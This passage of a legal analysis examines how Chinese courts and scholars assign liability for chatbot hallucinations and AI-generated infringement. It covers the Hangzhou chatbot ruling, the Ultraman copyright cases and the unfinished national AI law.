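Cheng avoids this difficulty by treating the output as the provider's own act. The people who build a chatbot select and label its training data and design its algorithms, so they have much more influence over its output than a company that only stores or transmits other people's messages has over those messages. Cheng would therefore not let chatbot providers rely on the Civil Code's notice rules, which protect an online service that promptly takes down a user's unlawful post. Yang would allow a similar "safe harbour" in some cases.

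Cheng's approach removes much of the need for Yuan's piercing rule, because if the chatbot's words are already the provider's, no veil separates Ms Lin from the provider. Cheng cites Yuan's 2017 article among the works that favour giving AI legal personality, but rejects the idea for current systems, partly because people still create them and decide to use them.

Attributing the words to the provider doesn't automatically make it liable. A defamatory statement has to reach a third person, so Ms Lin would usually have no claim if she had asked about herself and nobody else had seen the answer. If a user asks for a story about an invented crime, the output is fiction, and only someone who passes it on as fact should be liable.

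To decide negligence, Cheng would ask whether the provider could have prevented the error with the technology available at the time. If the chatbot had searched the web, a working link to its source would normally show enough care, even if the linked page was wrong. A link to a page that doesn't exist would show negligence. This test is practical because Ms Lin could check the link herself. If web search was off, Cheng would have courts allow for how hard it is to eliminate hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as facts). That could reward providers for leaving search off, even though it reduces errors, unless courts also ask whether it should have been on by default.

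Zhu Xiaofeng's *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* (2026), on AI-generated errors about people, focuses on who has to prove fault. Zhu would presume fault when a personal-information handler commits the infringement and apply ordinary fault liability in other cases. A false criminal record is information about an identifiable person, so if the provider counted as the handler, it would have to show that it had been careful. This would help Ms Lin considerably, because the provider holds the test results and complaint records.

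Zhu also proposes a rule for cases where nobody can tell whose conduct caused the error. Under Article 1254 of the Civil Code, if something falls from a block of flats and nobody can identify who threw it, the occupants who might have thrown it compensate the victim unless they can show that they didn't. Zhu would apply this by analogy to the providers and users who might have caused the error. This would help victims who don't know whom to sue, and the law wouldn't need to make AI a defendant. However, it could make an innocent property manager contribute to Ms Lin's loss.

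### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court decided a simpler case in 2025. 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, reports the facts and the court's reasoning in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*. On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he supplied admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot responded that it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

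Mr Liang did so, asking the company for 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false answer had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation. The court dismissed the claim, neither side appealed, and the judgment is final. According to *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (CTILS, 2026), the court ruled in December 2025 and announced on 29 December that the judgment had taken effect. The January 2026 date given by Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, must therefore be too late.

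The promise did not bind the company because AI is not a civil subject and so cannot make a legally binding declaration of intent. The court also refused to treat the chatbot as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to communicate a decision of its own or indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated. Social and commercial custom also did not yet make it reasonable to rely on such a promise.

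The court then classified the chatbot as a service, partly because the Interim Measures call it one, and so applied fault liability under Article 1165 rather than product liability. It gave four further reasons against no-fault liability: the chatbot has no specific use or workable quality standard, its output is not usually highly dangerous, the provider cannot sufficiently foresee and control what it generates, and no-fault liability could hold back the industry.

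Mr Liang complained of a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking information and pursuing his claim. These are purely economic losses, so the court would find the company's conduct wrongful only if it had breached a duty of care. The court described duties to screen strictly for content the law prohibits, to warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and to use the industry's usual methods of improving accuracy. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering. The court found no fault, no proof of loss, and no evidence that the false answer had affected Mr Liang's decision about where to apply.

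### Yuan's approach and product liability

Yuan's 2017 and 2020 proposals would probably have led to the same result on the false answer. Piercing the AI veil would have let Mr Liang claim compensation from the company, but he had proved no loss.

If limited personality included the power to make contracts, Mr Liang could argue that the chatbot had bound itself to pay the 100,000 yuan it promised. Piercing might then make the company honour a promise that none of its staff had made or approved. Yuan could avoid this by limiting AI's personality to liability for harm. Sun Na's guardianship model could also avoid it, since a ten-year-old who promised a stranger 100,000 yuan would need a guardian's approval. But both approaches add a legal status and then need an extra rule to reach the result the court had already reached.

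The judgment doesn't refute Yuan, however. The court applied the law as it stood, and he was proposing to change it.

Mr Liang would also have lost under product liability. He would not have needed to prove carelessness, but he would still have needed to prove a defect, damage and causation. The court's choice of fault liability therefore did not affect the result. The choice would matter much more to Ms Lin, whose loss is real. Under product liability, she could win even against a careful provider by showing that the chatbot was defective.

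The reasons for rejecting product liability vary in strength. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject is harder to inspect than a kettle, and the error rate that would make it defective is hard to set. But the provider's limited control is a weak reason for leaving the loss with Ms Lin, who has none. The provider can also spread the cost through its prices or insurance. Standards are developing too, and Cheng cites a 2025 national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, though security is not the same as accuracy.

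As a possible compromise, Liang Yuangao, in *Scenario-based Classification and Attribution of Tort Liability*, would apply product liability when generative AI is a component of a product and fault liability when a company provides it as a service. If defective AI made a care robot drop a patient, the manufacturer would be liable even if it was not at fault. This approach would be fairly easy to apply to physical injuries, but Ms Lin would still have to prove fault.

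Ms Lin's best argument may be that a false report of a conviction is more than an inaccuracy. Commenting on the case in 浙江法治报, Cheng says that generating "toxic", harmful or otherwise illegal information that the law expressly prohibits is enough to establish fault, whereas providers need only make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. The Interim Measures prohibit both harmful false information and infringement of reputation. If a defamatory answer counted as prohibited content, the provider would be at fault however carefully it had tested the system. But in his article on defamation, Cheng treats the statutory duties as duties of effort, so a false answer alone does not prove a breach. Courts will need to settle this point, which could decide whether Ms Lin receives 100,000 yuan or nothing.

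### The Ultraman cases

Providers have lost copyright cases. Shanghai Xinchuanghua, a company with rights in the Japanese superhero Ultraman, brought the two best-known ones.

On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service provider liable for images that infringed the Ultraman copyright, the law firm Linklaters (2024) reports in *China*. The provider's website had generated recognisable Ultraman pictures on request, using another company's model through an API. The court awarded 10,000 yuan even though the provider had not trained the model, but for that reason it refused to order the provider to delete Ultraman material from the training data. Jiang and Wu, in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, criticise the court for not first deciding whether copyright could protect the generated pictures. That question affects who owns the pictures,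 but they can copy Ultraman even if nobody owns them.

The Hangzhou case concerned a platform whose users uploaded Ultraman images, trained small models on them and shared the models. According to CMS, a law firm, the defendant was Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, and the Hangzhou Internet Court gave judgment on 25 September 2024. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, explains that the court found the platform had not directly created or distributed the infringing content. But the platform had failed to take reasonable preventive measures, so the court held it liable for contributing to the infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan. The court also rejected the platform's safe-harbour defence. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December.

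Cheng quotes a Hangzhou judgment, apparently the appeal in this case, on what courts should consider when deciding whether a provider was careful enough, including the type of service, the state of the technology, the cost and feasibility of safer designs, and the effect of liability on the industry. A provider can avoid being found at fault by proving that it took measures appropriate to the technology of the time. This is harder for a copyright owner than product liability, but easier than having to reconstruct the provider's precautions without its help.

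The two results are compatible because the Guangzhou company's service generated the pictures in response to ordinary requests, while the Hangzhou platform's users supplied both the images and the specialised models. Neither court needed to treat an AI as a defendant to draw this distinction.

Sometimes the user is the obvious defendant. In a Beijing Internet Court case that Cheng describes, a man used AI to turn a woman's profile photograph into cartoon images with exposed breasts. He posted one in a group chat they were both in and, after she repeatedly told him to stop, sent more to her privately. The court called the software a tool and held the man liable for infringing her right to reputation.

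### Precedent and the unfinished AI law

Earlier judgments do not generally bind Chinese courts, although the Supreme People's Court selects some "guiding cases" that judges should refer to in similar disputes. The chatbot ruling is therefore a precedent only in a loose sense, though Sixth Tone, a Chinese English-language news site, describes it as establishing one in *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. Lawyers can cite the judgment and judges may find it persuasive, but another court could classify a chatbot differently. The Hangzhou Ultraman ruling has somewhat more authority because an appeal court upheld it.

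Ivy Liang writes that Chinese courts have firmly based liability for generative AI on fault. It is plausible that they are moving that way, but the evidence is thin. The chatbot company had been careful and its user had proved no loss, while the Hangzhou Ultraman platform had been careless. None of these courts had to decide whether a careful provider is liable when its chatbot causes a serious, proven loss.

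Legislation could settle that question, but China had no national law devoted to AI as of 4 November 2026, as Caixin (2026) reports in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*. On 3 November, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law. The agency had made a similar promise in July, according to TMTPost (2026) in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. In March, the head of the national legislature's standing committee spoke only of more research on AI legislation, as MLex (2026) notes in *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions*. The committee's proposed agenda for its 2–6 November session, which Yicai (2026) published in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行*, included bills on finance, water and Antarctica but none on AI.

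Scholars have moved faster, with one group circulating a draft AI law in March 2024 and another, at Zhejiang University, releasing one in October 2026. The 2024 draft, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), is titled *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* but has no official status. Article 7 would make developers, providers and users each bear "corresponding legal liabilities" for their own activities. It includes developers more clearly than the Interim Measures do, but a court could not tell from the word "corresponding" how to divide Ms Lin's 100,000 yuan.

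The draft also leaves little room for AI as a legal subject. Article 36 would allow copyright in some AI-generated works but require the owner to be a human, a legal person or another legal entity. The user would own the work unless the user and the provider had agreed otherwise. This deals with the intellectual-property question in Yuan's 2020 abstract without giving the AI any rights.

Sun Xiaoxia (2026), who heads a digital law institute at Zhejiang University, is more open to the idea in *中國人工智能立法*, an essay on what the AI law should contain. He thinks liability should mostly remain with developers, deployers and users, because being able to perform a task is different from understanding and judging it. But he accepts that lawmakers might one day discuss limited personality for highly autonomous systems as a way to assign liability and distribute risk. This resembles Yuan's functional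 argument of 2020, though Sun treats limited personality only as a possibility for the future.

Yuan proposed compulsory insurance, but Article 26 of the 2024 draft would only encourage developers and providers to buy cover, including third-party liability insurance. Article 44 would let insurers inspect a policyholder's safety measures and ask for a higher premium if it neglected them. If an uninsured provider went bankrupt after a court had ordered it to pay Ms Lin, she would have to join its other creditors and might recover very little.
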